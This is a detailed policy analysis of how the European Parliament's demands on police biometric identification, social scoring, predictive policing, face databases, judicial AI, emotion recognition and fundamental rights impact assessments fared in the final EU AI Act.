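Parliament's negotiators eventually considered a similar exchange. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, drawing on reporting by the news site Euractiv, described a draft that let police use biometric identification to look for suspects in about ten kinds of crime with a maximum sentence of at least five years. In return, the Act would prohibit three other practices: collecting face images in bulk from the internet to build databases, using biometrics to infer traits such as sexuality, and recognising emotions in workplaces and schools.

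It is doubtful that Parliament needed to concede so much to get these prohibitions. The October note records that governments had already "indicated openness" to a ban on collecting face images, and it mentions a ban on emotion recognition limited to work and education as one possible compromise. But governments may have been open to these bans only because they expected exceptions for the police in return, and their openness did not commit them to agreeing. The public documents don't show what the Council would have accepted if Parliament had refused to change its position on live RBI.

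The police exceptions took up much of the final round of talks in December, which lasted more than 30 hours. In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published a text that the Council put forward during those talks. The text listed 19 kinds of crime, from terrorism to trafficking in cultural goods, with a maximum sentence of at least four years. For recorded footage, it required only that users notify the authorities.

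Parliament was divided over the Council's demands. Citing Euractiv, Henning writes that Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two lead Members, supported them at least for a time. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, whose party governed Spain and wanted a deal while Spain held the Council presidency. Brando Benifei, the other lead Member and also a Social Democrat, opposed them. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a counter-offer with more prohibitions, but by then a ban on live biometric identification without exceptions was no longer realistic.

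### What the Act says about live use

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, prohibits police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to locate or identify a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

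Annex II lists 16 kinds of crime, the number Spain had suggested in October, but includes environmental crime and the hijacking of aircraft or ships in place of arson and racism. The exception for missing people is broader than the one in the Council's December text, which covered only victims of particular crimes.

Article 5(2) to (7) sets out what has to happen before, during and after a search:

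1. The country passes a law that allows some or all of the exceptions, and sends it to the Commission within 30 days. It may set stricter rules than the Act.
2. The police assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency, they may register it later.
3. A judge, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding, authorises the search. In an emergency, the police may start first, but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they stop at once and delete the data and results.
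4. The police use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, within limits on time, place and the people concerned.
5. The police notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. These authorities report to the Commission every year, and the Commission publishes totals.

Some of these safeguards are stronger than those in the Council's December text, which gave the police 48 hours to request authorisation and let them postpone the rights assessment in an emergency. The Act is weaker in other ways. The December text required authorisation from a judge, as Spain had suggested in October, but the Act also accepts an administrative authority, as the Commission had originally proposed. The Act also dropped the special power that the Council's text gave the Commission, "systemic oversight and control" of how countries used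 live RBI. It left out the figures on watch lists and errors from the October note as well, so the public totals may not show how well the systems work.

### What the Act says about recordings

Parliament gained more on recorded footage, though less than early reports suggested. Article 26(10) requires police to obtain authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority when they use RBI on recordings to search for a particular suspect or convicted person. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. The article also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. The Council had offered only notification, so Parliament's demand for authorisation made a difference.

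Henning's early account of the deal mentioned people suspected or convicted of a "serious crime", but the final article covers any criminal offence. Police also need no authorisation when they first identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. Spain's October note had suggested such an exemption. The final exemption would probably cover the burglary in Lyon, where police had an image of the offender but not a name.

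The ban on live use has applied since February 2025. But the Digital Omnibus postponed Article 26(10) along with other high-risk duties, so police do not yet need the authorisation the article requires.

### One suspect under each text

Suppose police suspect a man of murder and expect him to pass through a busy railway station on Saturday. They want to compare the face of everyone who enters with his photograph. They also want to compare the photograph with faces in last week's recordings to see whether he has been there before.

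| Text | Live search on Saturday | Search of last week's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament's model law, 2020 | Yes, if disclosed, targeted and limited in time | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Leaked Commission draft, 2021 | Yes, with prior authorisation | Probably the same |
| Commission proposal, 2021 | Yes, if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority agrees | Yes, without special authorisation |
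| Parliament's resolution, October 2021 | No, until the moratorium ends | No, until the moratorium ends |
| Council's general approach, 2022 | Yes, on much the same conditions as in the proposal | Yes, without special authorisation |
| Parliament's negotiating position, 2023 | No | No |
| Council's text, December 2023 | Yes, if national law allows it and a judge agrees | Yes, after notifying the authorities |
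| AI Act, 2024 | Yes, if national law allows it and a judge or independent authority agrees | Yes, with authorisation from a judge or administrative authority |

The second "no" in Parliament's 2023 position arose because Parliament defined serious crime by referring to Article 83 of the TFEU, which lists crimes with a cross-border dimension. According to a footnote in Spain's October note, the article includes corruption but not murder. With a judge's permission, police could have searched the recordings for a drug trafficker but not for an ordinary murderer. Presumably few Members intended this, and it gave the Council a good reason to ask for changes.

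The Commission's proposal and the final Act both prohibit a live biometric search for someone suspected only of stealing a bicycle. Under the Council's 2022 text, a government could have allowed one by adding theft to its list, provided that theft carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. In Germany, the maximum sentence for ordinary theft is exactly five years.

If a station's owner hired a private firm to look for known troublemakers using live remote biometric identification, only Parliament's texts of 2020 and 2023 would have clearly prohibited it. The AI Act leaves such cases to data protection law, which already restricts the use of biometric data but has no specific rule for live identification.

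### Grading Parliament's demands

The final rules for the police are closer to Parliament's 2020 draft than to its later demands. A reader who compares them only with the 2020 draft could conclude that Parliament got much of what it wanted, but Parliament retreated a long way from its 2023 position.

| Parliament's demand | Result in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Targeted use, limited in time and subject to review (2020) | Kept for live police use |
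| Use by public authorities only (2020) | Dropped |
| Disclosure of every use (2020) | Replaced: notice to authorities and yearly totals |
| Permanent prohibition for gait, voice and similar features (2021) | Narrowed: same rules as for faces |
| Moratorium on identifying people by their faces (2021) | Narrowed for live use; replaced by authorisation for recordings |
| Ban on biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance (2021) | Narrowed: live ban with exceptions, and no untargeted searches of recordings |
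| All biometric identification by police treated as high-risk (2021) | Narrowed: remote identification only |
| Live ban for every user and purpose (2023) | Narrowed: police only, with three exceptions |
| Recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's authorisation (2023) | Narrowed: any offence, and a judge is not always necessary |

The moratorium counts as "narrowed" for live use here because police still may not use facial recognition in most of the situations it would have covered. That grade is open to argument, since the Act contains no pause and none of the tests that Parliament wanted the technology to pass first. A strict grader could call the demand "dropped" and treat the safeguards as a different idea.

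### A ban or a legal basis?

The negotiators describe the result as a ban with narrow exceptions. In the Council's summary, reposted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023), police may "exceptionally" use live remote biometric identification where strictly necessary. Many campaigners disagree with the negotiators' description, and Ella Jakubowska of EDRi said in December 2023 that the law had, for the first time in the EU, taken steps to legalise live facial recognition in public. Both descriptions fit some of the text, and which is more accurate depends on what the law allowed before.

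Live facial recognition by police was already subject to EU law. Article 10 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police, allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary, with safeguards, and usually only if EU or national law authorises it. Christakis and Becuywe found that the Commission's proposal went further in two ways. It completely ruled out certain uses, such as identifying people at a protest or looking for suspects in crimes not on its list, and it required authorisation for each search, which EU law had not done before. Both additions are in the final Act.

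Taken literally, the campaigners' claim is wrong. Recital 38 states that the Act is not intended to provide the legal basis for processing personal data under the Directive. Formally, police can do less than they could before, and they would break the Act if they relied on Article 5(1)(h) without a supporting national law.

The claim is stronger as a prediction about politics. Before the Act, a government that wanted live facial recognition had to argue that scanning whole crowds could sometimes be strictly necessary, while the EU's data protection authorities were calling for a complete ban. Now it can point to an EU law that names acceptable purposes and describes a procedure, and copy both into a national bill. National courts can still find a particular law or search disproportionate, but rejecting the practice altogether will be harder.

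The exceptions limit the reasons for a search and the number of people police may look for, but not the number of people the cameras scan. Finding one murder suspect at a station may involve checking tens of thousands of faces. The listed crimes also include drug trafficking and armed robbery, which police in any large city investigate routinely. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports a warning from the law professor Douwe Korff that systems under test in regulatory sandboxes would need neither a rights assessment nor registration, which might leave a way around the safeguards.

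Which description proves more accurate will depend largely on national parliaments. In a country that passes no law to use the exceptions, the police may not use live RBI in public places at all, which is what Parliament asked for in 2023. But a later government can change this with an ordinary national law, which Parliament's version would have prevented.

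## What became of the bans on social scoring, predictive policing and face databases?

In its October 2021 resolution on policing and criminal justice, Parliament addressed facial recognition in public places. It also backed a ban on mass scoring of people, opposed using AI to predict who will commit a crime, and called for bans on police use of private face databases and on AI that proposes court decisions. None of these four demands entered the AI Act as Parliament had worded it.

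| Demand, October 2021 | Commission proposal, April 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on mass scoring of people (paragraph 32) | Banned for public authorities | Narrowed: only scores that lead to certain kinds of unfair treatment, though companies are covered too |
| No predictions of who will commit a crime (paragraph 24) | High-risk | Narrowed: only predictions that rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
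| No police use of private face databases (paragraph 28) | No specific rule | Replaced: nobody may use AI to build face databases by untargeted scraping |
| No AI that proposes judicial decisions (paragraph 16) | High-risk | Replaced: high-risk duties |

The four paragraphs also differ in strength. The European Parliament "calls for" a ban in paragraphs 16 and 28. In paragraph 32 it "supports" a ban that others had recommended, and in paragraph 24 it "opposes" a practice without saying what the law should do about it.

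The scope of the surviving clauses depends partly on how the European Commission interprets them. It explained its interpretation, with dozens of examples, in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), is dated 4 February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply, and postpones formal adoption until the translations are ready. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the guidelines have been available in every official EU language since 29 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a court could reject any of the examples below.

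### Social scoring was already in the proposal

Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or characteristics, and then treating them better or worse because of the rating. The demand to ban it started outside Parliament. In June 2019, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent group set up by the Commission, called for a ban in its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists "Ban AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals" first among the report's 15 most eye-catching recommendations. ALLAI's founders had worked on the report. The digital rights group Access Now welcomed the call for a ban in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, though it disliked most of the report, which it thought put the spread of AI ahead of human rights.

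The Commission included a ban in its April 2021 proposal. Parliament's later resolution therefore endorsed a demand that the Commission had already accepted, and paragraph 32 of the resolution attributes the idea to the expert group.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal mentions a 2021 parliamentary resolution "on AI in criminal matters", but Parliament had not yet adopted one, and the footnote cites the draft report. The Commission's drafters evidently knew of Parliament's work before the vote, but any passage on scoring in that draft could only have repeated what the Commission's own experts had recommended in 2019.

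The Commission's April 2021 version of the social scoring ban applied only to public authorities and those acting for them, and only to scores of people's "trustworthiness". On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, then chairing the Council, circulated a first compromise text that extended the ban to private actors. According to the Council of the EU, Slovenia based this text on discussions among the governments and on written comments from 18 of them, so the timing, less than two months after Parliament's resolution, does not show that Parliament persuaded them. Parliament had not clearly asked for the change either. The first half of paragraph 32 supports a ban on scoring "individuals" without specifying who does the scoring, while the second half condemns scoring by public authorities. Legal scholars, including Smuha et al. (2021) in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, were also calling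 for stronger protection against social scoring. By the time the trilogues began, the Council's and Parliament's mandates both covered companies, so that point did not need negotiating.

The same Slovenian text added a sentence to a recital to protect "lawful evaluation practices" carried out for a specific purpose. Governments were willing to include companies in the ban but didn't want to outlaw credit checks. The final Act contains a similar sentence.

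Article 5(1)(c) now prohibits an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to worse treatment of one of two kinds:

- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from;
- treatment that is unjustified, or out of proportion to the behaviour.

The European Commission gives the example of a municipality that scores its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores, partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. The Act forbids this. It permits a car insurer to raise the premium of a customer whose in-car device shows regular speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. The insurer also scores behaviour over time, but both the data and the penalty concern driving. A life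 insurer that set its prices using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank could break the rule, although the Commission's original text would not have prohibited this.

The Act's ban on social scoring goes further than Parliament did by covering companies and setting no threshold of scale, so scoring only a few hundred people can break it. But it is narrower in that it requires a particular kind of harm. Parliament had condemned "any form of normative citizen scoring on a large scale by public authorities", especially in law enforcement and the judiciary. The Commission, however, reads the Act as letting police score people using data from several areas of their lives if the data are relevant to preventing or prosecuting crime and the consequences are proportionate. That is the main reason for grading the demand as narrowed. Someone who takes "normative citizen scoring" to mean a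 general mark for being a good citizen could fairly say the demand was kept, because the Act bans that in almost any form a government would find useful. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced action under it.

### Predicting who will commit a crime

Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. In paragraph 24 of the resolution, Parliament argued that such software can find patterns but cannot show what causes them, and so cannot reliably predict what an individual will do. In February 2020, the police departments of New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, told members visiting the United States that they had phased out their programmes, which they described as ineffective and discriminatory. Parliament said the departments' switch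 to community policing had reduced crime, but gave no figures.

Paragraph 24 takes the mild position that a prediction "cannot constitute the sole basis for an intervention", but it also opposes any police use of AI to identify likely offenders from historical data, past behaviour, group membership, location "or any other such characteristics". That list seems to cover any system for predicting individual criminality.

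The Commission proposed classifying police tools for assessing individuals as high-risk rather than banning predictive policing. The Council at first wanted even less regulation, and Slovenia's compromise text removed "crime analytics", software that searches large sets of police data for hidden patterns, from the high-risk list. Parliament then included a ban in its negotiating position of June 2023, and negotiators narrowed it in the trilogue.

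| | Resolution, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour | Individuals and groups | Individuals and groups | Individuals |
| Basis of the prediction | Past behaviour, group membership, location and similar data | Profiling or personality traits, including location, or past criminal behaviour | Solely profiling or personality traits |
| Offences | Crimes | Crimes and administrative offences | Crimes |
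| Who must comply | Police and other law enforcement bodies | Anyone | Anyone, but mainly police and those acting for them |

The most important word in the predictive policing ban is "solely", because a prediction that rests partly on something other than profiling or personality traits may escape the ban. Profiling here means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, and a recital of the Act lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of traits. To stop police from adding a token extra factor, the European Commission says that any such factor must be "real, substantial and meaningful". Article 5(1)(d) also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

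The Commission considers that a police tool for assessing the risk of children becoming violent or stealing is likely to break the ban if it raises a child's score because a brother, sister or friend has a high score. In the Commission's example, police then register the child and carry out extra checks. The Commission accepts software that uses past crime rates and street maps to score city districts for burglary or knife crime, so that police can decide where to patrol, because the software makes no prediction about any particular person. If police then added a district's score to a profile of someone who lives there, the system would count as person-based and could fall under the ban.

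Parliament may not have meant to oppose these maps, in which case they aren't one of its losses. Paragraph 24 mentions location, but there Parliament objected to using it to identify "people likely to commit a crime", and elsewhere the resolution lists "crime hotspot analytics" as a separate item under forecasting. The loss on groups is also smaller than it appears in the table, because the Commission thinks that applying a group profile, such as one of typical gang members, to one person counts as profiling that person.

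Parliament lost most on its opposition to predictions based on past behaviour. Tools for predicting reoffending depend on such behaviour, and Annex III of the Act (European Union, 2024) lists them as high-risk, along with police profiling during investigations. In the Commission's reading, a prison authority may use AI to help decide on early release if the software only supports a human assessment of the prisoner's past offences and conduct.

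The Act is worded more like Parliament's mild position than its strong one, since both the Act and the mild position depend on a word like "sole", but the Act applies earlier. Parliament's mild rule covers the decision to intervene, so police could produce any prediction they liked as long as they had another reason to act. The Act prohibits some predictions outright, even if an officer reviews the score before acting on it. Police must already have facts linking the person to a crime. On this point the Act is stricter than Parliament's mild position, though far weaker than its strong one.

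### From searching face databases to building them

Clearview AI is an American company that collected photographs of faces from social networks and other websites and sells searches of them. A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software looks for the same face in the collection. In 2021, Parliament said the collection held more than three billion pictures and that the company had gathered them illegally. It called on member states to make their police disclose whether they used Clearview or anything similar, and called for a ban on "the use of private facial recognition databases in law enforcement".

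The Commission's proposal contained no such ban. In June 2023, Parliament added a different one, on creating face databases by "untargeted scraping" of images from the internet or security cameras, as Pingen reports. Scraping means collecting data automatically, and it is untargeted when the software takes whatever faces it finds instead of looking for particular people. This ban survived the bargaining over live facial recognition and became Article 5(1)(e), in nearly the same words. The law therefore contains the ban Parliament proposed in 2023, but not the one it called for in its 2021 resolution.

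The two bans overlap less than the shared reference to face databases suggests:

- **A police force searches a private database that a company built lawfully.** Parliament's 2021 ban would have prevented this, and Article 5(1)(e) does not.
- **A company scrapes faces and sells searches only to banks.** The 2021 ban would not have applied, because no police are involved. The Act prohibits the scraping.
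- **A police force builds its own database by scraping.** The database is not private, so the 2021 ban would probably not have applied either, but the Act does.

The most important case is a database completed before the ban began to apply in February 2025. The European Commission considers that Article 5(1)(e) does not cover such a database unless someone expands it by further scraping with AI. The clause also does not cover identifying someone, which has its own rules. An officer who searched three billion old photographs would therefore not breach Article 5(1)(e), even though this was the practice that had alarmed Parliament. The officer might well breach data protection law, which still governs the old collection and its use. The resolution cites an opinion from the EU's data protection authorities that police use of such a service would "likely not be consistent" with that law, but this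 was already the position in 2021, and Parliament had wanted something clearer.

The Commission's example of a forbidden practice describes a company much like Clearview, without naming it. The company scrapes faces from social media, converts them into mathematical descriptions and compares them with pictures that its customers upload. Police may still have software search the internet for images of one particular criminal, because that search is targeted. The Commission says a firm would still break the rule if it scraped one group of people after another until it had everyone. But the clause applies only when AI does the scraping. A firm could argue that its simple web crawler is not AI, and a court may eventually have to decide how much of the collecting and sorting counts as scraping by AI.

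The ban that replaced Parliament's original demand is not obviously weaker. It applies to everyone and can stop a database from growing before any police force becomes a customer. However, it does not specifically address the police, who were the subject of the original demand.

### Judges may still use AI

The call for a ban on AI that proposes judicial decisions comes at the end of paragraph 16, after a long passage on human responsibility. Parliament insisted that a human who can be held accountable must take every decision with legal effect, and that judges must keep their discretion in each case. But it praised some court software, such as the tools for searching case law mentioned in paragraph 5. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament noted that courts in several countries use AI to help with pre-trial detention, sentencing and probation, and said this has harmed the chances of people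 of colour. Courts in the EU that had such tools used them mainly in civil cases, according to the resolution.

The Commission's proposal had already put AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case, on the high-risk list. Parliament's resolution asked for a ban on AI proposals to judges, but Parliament dropped the idea from its 2023 negotiating position, when it had real power over the text, so the Council never had to reject it. That position kept courts on the high-risk list and extended the entry to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The final Act includes that extension.

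A recital of the Act says that AI may support judges but must not replace them in making the final decision. Software that only anonymises judgments or handles other administrative work is not high-risk. "Proposing" a decision would ordinarily mean suggesting a sentence or drafting a judgment for a judge to consider. Neither the recital nor the high-risk duties, which the Digital Omnibus has postponed, prevent a program from doing this.

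Part of paragraph 16 was already law, so it did not need new legislation. As the resolution notes, EU data protection rules give people a right not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The ban on AI proposals would have added protection where a judge formally decides but tends to follow the AI's proposal.

The European Commission's guidelines include a borderline example of what Article 5(1)(d) permits. A judge uses an AI tool to assess risk when deciding whether to keep someone accused of a serious crime in custody before trial. Developers trained the tool on the criminal histories of people in similar cases, along with age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. The Commission considers this permitted because the tool supports a human assessment of objective facts. The same clause would forbid the tool if it predicted crime from income, age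 and employment alone, and no facts linked the person to an offence.

The permitted example is open to challenge. The exemption in Article 5(1)(d) covers assessments of a person's "involvement" in a criminal activity, but a judge at a detention hearing must also consider whether the accused will commit another crime or flee. Those are predictions, and the facts of the alleged crime may be of little help in making them. The Commission could reply that the exemption is only one way to escape the ban, and that a judge who weighs the whole case is not relying solely on a profile. But the prohibition concerns the basis of the risk assessment, so the answer may depend on whether a court considers only the software's output or all of the judge's reasoning. If the court considered only the output, the clause on predicting crime might restore some of what Parliament wanted in paragraph 16.

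### Emotions and biometric categories

Two further prohibitions in Article 5 go back to Parliament's 2023 position rather than its 2021 resolution. One concerns biometric categorisation, which sorts people by their faces, voices or other bodily features. According to Pingen, Parliament wanted to ban systems that use sensitive characteristics such as gender, race, ethnicity, citizenship status, religion and political orientation. Article 5(1)(g) covers race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, and sex life or sexual orientation, but not gender or citizenship status. It also exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, including by police. For example, it forbids software meant to infer someone's religion from their face or tattoos, but police may sort images of child abuse by eye colour or scars to help identify victims.

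The other prohibition covers emotion recognition, which is AI that infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as facial expressions or tone of voice. In 2021, Parliament questioned the science behind it and expressed "strong concern" about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that tested a lie detector for travellers in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. The system analysed 38 tiny facial movements during an automated webcam interview. Parliament asked the Commission to stop funding biometric projects likely to lead to mass surveillance, but it did not specifically call for a ban on emotion recognition. Smuha et al. called for one the same year. Parliament followed in 2023 with a proposed ban covering police, border control, workplaces and education.

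Article 5(1)(f) keeps the ban on emotion recognition only for workplaces and education, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. In the European Commission's examples, a call centre may use software to track anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. A recital justifies the ban partly on the grounds that the science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The same objection applies at a border, yet the final Act allows migration authorities to use lie detectors and similar tools as high-risk systems if other EU or national law permits them. The ban therefore does not cover a system like iBorderCtrl, which had prompted Parliament's concern.

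## Did compulsory fundamental rights impact assessments survive?

The duty survived, and it covers more organisations than Parliament named in its 2021 resolution. Before first using most kinds of high-risk AI, including the court software and border lie detectors that the Act still allows, a public body must describe in writing whom the system may harm and how. But the negotiators dropped the requirement to consult the people affected, and the Act keeps police forces' findings from the public. Article 27, which contains the duty, also does not forbid a body from using the system after a bad result.

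The Act calls this document a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, has to write it, because the effects of the same software depend on who uses it and for what. A city might use a program that finds unusual benefit claims to help people who filled in the form wrongly or to cut off their payments, and the company that sold the program may not know which.

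### From a recital to an article

In recital 40 of its 2020 model law, the European Parliament wrote that public authorities should assess the impact on fundamental rights before using high-risk technology to support decisions that directly and significantly affect citizens. No article repeated this, so it would not have bound anyone. In recital 13, Parliament asked only that the national authorities that would check high-risk systems take account of any self-assessment by the developer or deployer.

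The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not require public authorities to assess the effects of AI systems on fundamental rights. The closest provision required users of high-risk systems to use the provider's information when carrying out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). This added little because EU data protection law already required a DPIA for risky uses of personal data.

Six months later, in paragraph 20 of its resolution on policing and criminal justice, the European Parliament called for a compulsory fundamental rights impact assessment before the police or courts put any AI system into use. The assessment was to define the safeguards needed against each risk. Parliament wanted "the active engagement of civil society" and, as far as possible, the assessment published before the system was used. It did not specify who should carry out the assessment, though it stressed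 the expertise of data protection authorities and fundamental rights agencies. In paragraph 21, it also called for regular audits by an independent authority, with the results in public registers.

The demand then entered the negotiations on the Act. The civil liberties committee, which had drafted the 2021 resolution, shared responsibility for the file with the internal market committee. The two committees debated about 3,000 amendments on 30 June 2022, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that much of the discussion was about protecting fundamental rights. Members also faced pressure from more than 120 human rights and civil society groups that had criticised the Commission's proposal, according to Pop's *Protecting fundamental rights in the age of AI*. The 2021 resolution was therefore one of several possible sources for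 what followed.

In June 2023, Parliament adopted a full article on these assessments, Article 29a. The two-column text on EUR-Lex shows no corresponding text from the Commission. Unlike the 2021 demand, Article 29a applied to public and private deployers of all listed high-risk systems except those for critical infrastructure, such as energy and water supply.

### Four versions compared

| | Recital 40, 2020 | Paragraph 20, 2021 | Article 29a, 2023 | Article 27, 2024 |
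|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Public authorities using high-risk AI for important decisions | Not specified, but for every police or court system | Nearly all deployers of listed high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| What it contains | Not specified | Risks to rights, and safeguards | Nine items, including legality, environmental harm and a mitigation plan | Six items, including affected groups, risks of harm and human oversight |
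| Who is consulted | Nobody | Civil society | Authorities and representatives of affected groups, with six weeks to reply | Nobody |
| What is published | Nothing | As much as possible, before use | A summary, by public authorities and some companies | A summary, by public authorities other than police, migration and border bodies |
| Does a bad result stop use? | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, if the deployer has no plan to reduce the harm | Not under this article |

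Article 27 also exempts critical infrastructure. The wording adopted in 2024 is on the *Article 27* page of the AI Act Service Desk, an official help site.

### What the trilogue removed

The Act dropped the assessment requirement for most private companies. Under Parliament's version, a supermarket chain that used AI to rank job applicants would have had to assess the effects on them. Under the Act, it does not have to, although recruitment software is high-risk and the chain must follow other rules.

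The FRIA duty on banks and insurers is what remains of a much wider duty on the private sector in the 2023 position, where Article 29a covered credit scoring and nearly everything else on the high-risk list. Commentators sometimes describe credit scoring and insurance as additions to the FRIA duty, but this is true only in comparison with the 2021 demand, which concerned just police and courts.

The assessment's required contents also shrank. Parliament wanted deployers to verify that the use complied with fundamental rights law, look specifically at marginalised and vulnerable people, consider the environment, and detail how they would reduce any harm they found. The Act requires deployers to set out the "specific risks of harm" to the people affected and the measures to take if those risks materialise. A deployer can meet the requirement on measures with a plan for handling complaints afterwards,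 without planning how to reduce the harm.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that Article 27 addresses rights only indirectly, because its list of what an assessment must cover refers to harm. An official who looks only for harm may miss a breach of rights, such as when a system treats someone unfairly because of her ethnicity but she loses no money. However, the opening words of Article 27 require an assessment of "the impact on fundamental rights", so a court could read the list in that light. The paper also mixes up Parliament's text and the Act, since its summary of Article 27 includes environmental considerations and a detailed mitigation plan, which were in Parliament's text but not in the Act.

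The negotiators also removed the consultation requirement. Parliament's text would have required deployers, except small and medium-sized companies, to notify the national authority and "relevant stakeholders" and to involve representatives of the affected groups as far as possible. Equality bodies, consumer agencies and others would have had six weeks to respond. The Act moves the idea to recital 96, which, according to *Proposing PaFRIA*, only suggests involving stakeholders.

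Parliament's text required a deployer that could not produce a detailed plan to reduce the risks to "refrain from putting the high-risk AI system into use" and to alert the national authority and the system's supplier. This safeguard was limited because the deployer judged its own plan, and nobody had to approve the plan before the system went live. The clause would have stopped a deployer that admitted it had no answer to a serious problem, but few organisations would admit that in writing.

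### What the negotiators added

Under Article 27, every deployer that carries out a FRIA must send the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form, except in certain emergencies. Parliament's text had required deployers to notify the authority during the assessment but did not clearly require them to submit the finished document. Small companies, which Parliament had excused from notifying anyone, must send their results too if Article 27 covers them. Deployers must also describe how long and how often they will use the system, in more detail than Parliament had asked for.

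Parliament wanted deployers to carry out a new assessment if they found, once the system was running, that the original no longer met the criteria. The Act requires them only to update the information. In both versions, a deployer may rely in similar cases on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. A second city whose office operates in the same way could therefore reuse much of the first city's work.

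The final law narrows the compulsory assessment that Parliament called for in its 2021 resolution, because police and courts need one only for high-risk systems and the resolution had said "any". It drops the involvement of civil society, which appears only in a recital that creates no duty. It also drops independent audits, at least as a general requirement. Compared with Parliament's 2023 position, the law narrows the assessment's scope and content and drops the duty to refrain from use.

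### A register with a closed section

A separate part of the Act governs publication. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 49*. Annex VIII, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires them to enter their own details, a link to the provider's entry, and a summary of the FRIA's findings. A resident could look up whether her city uses AI to decide on benefits and read a short account of the risks. Banks and insurers do not have to register as deployers, so their assessments go only to the market surveillance authority.

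The European Union text sets different rules for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control bodies, which register in a "secure non-public section" of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Under Article 49(4), quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, they enter only the first three items on the deployer's list. The FRIA summary is the fourth, so it is missing even from the closed section, although the police must still send their assessment results to the market surveillance authority.

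This reverses the priorities of the 2021 resolution. Parliament had asked for openness from the police in particular, including about which companies built their tools and how often those tools produced false matches. It wanted the Commission to gather information about police AI "in a single place". The Act created one but closed it to the public. Article 29a required public authorities to publish a summary, with no exception for the police.

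The outcome is better for courts, the other subject of paragraph 20. The closed section covers biometrics, law enforcement, and migration and border systems. The high-risk list puts the administration of justice under a separate heading, so a court that uses AI to help interpret the law would presumably have to register in the public section and include a summary of its FRIA.

One reason for some secrecy is that a fraudster or smuggler who knows exactly what a system looks for can try to avoid it. Parliament had asked for publication only "to the greatest extent possible", which left room to withhold operational details. The Act, however, withholds the whole summary, including facts that would not help criminals, such as which groups the system is more likely to get wrong.

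### A welfare office buys a system

A city welfare office might want software that scores new benefit claims and flags suspicious ones for an investigator. The 2021 demand would not have required the office to do anything, because the office is neither a police force nor a court. A police force introducing similar software to investigate fraud would have had to assess it, involve civil society and publish as much as it could beforehand.

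Under the Act, the office probably needs a fundamental rights impact assessment, because the high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. A system that scores claimants almost certainly profiles them, and a system that profiles people is high-risk even if, as the seller might argue, its flags only prepare a decision.

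The office then works through the six items in Article 27. Its answers might look like this:

| Item | What the office might write |
|---|---|
| Process | The software scores each claim, and an investigator reviews the flagged ones before any payment stops |
| Period and frequency | Every working day for three years |
| People affected | Claimants, and the partners and children who depend on the payments |
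| Risks of harm | Wrong flags delay payments, and people with irregular earnings may receive more of them |
| Human oversight | Investigators see the reasons for a flag and can dismiss it |
| If harm occurs | Claimants can complain, and the office pays what it owes |

The office sends its results to the market surveillance authority and enters a summary in the public part of the database. It does not have to consult any claimants or welfare advisers first. That could be a serious gap, because advice centre staff may know better than the office what happens to a family whose rent money arrives three weeks late.

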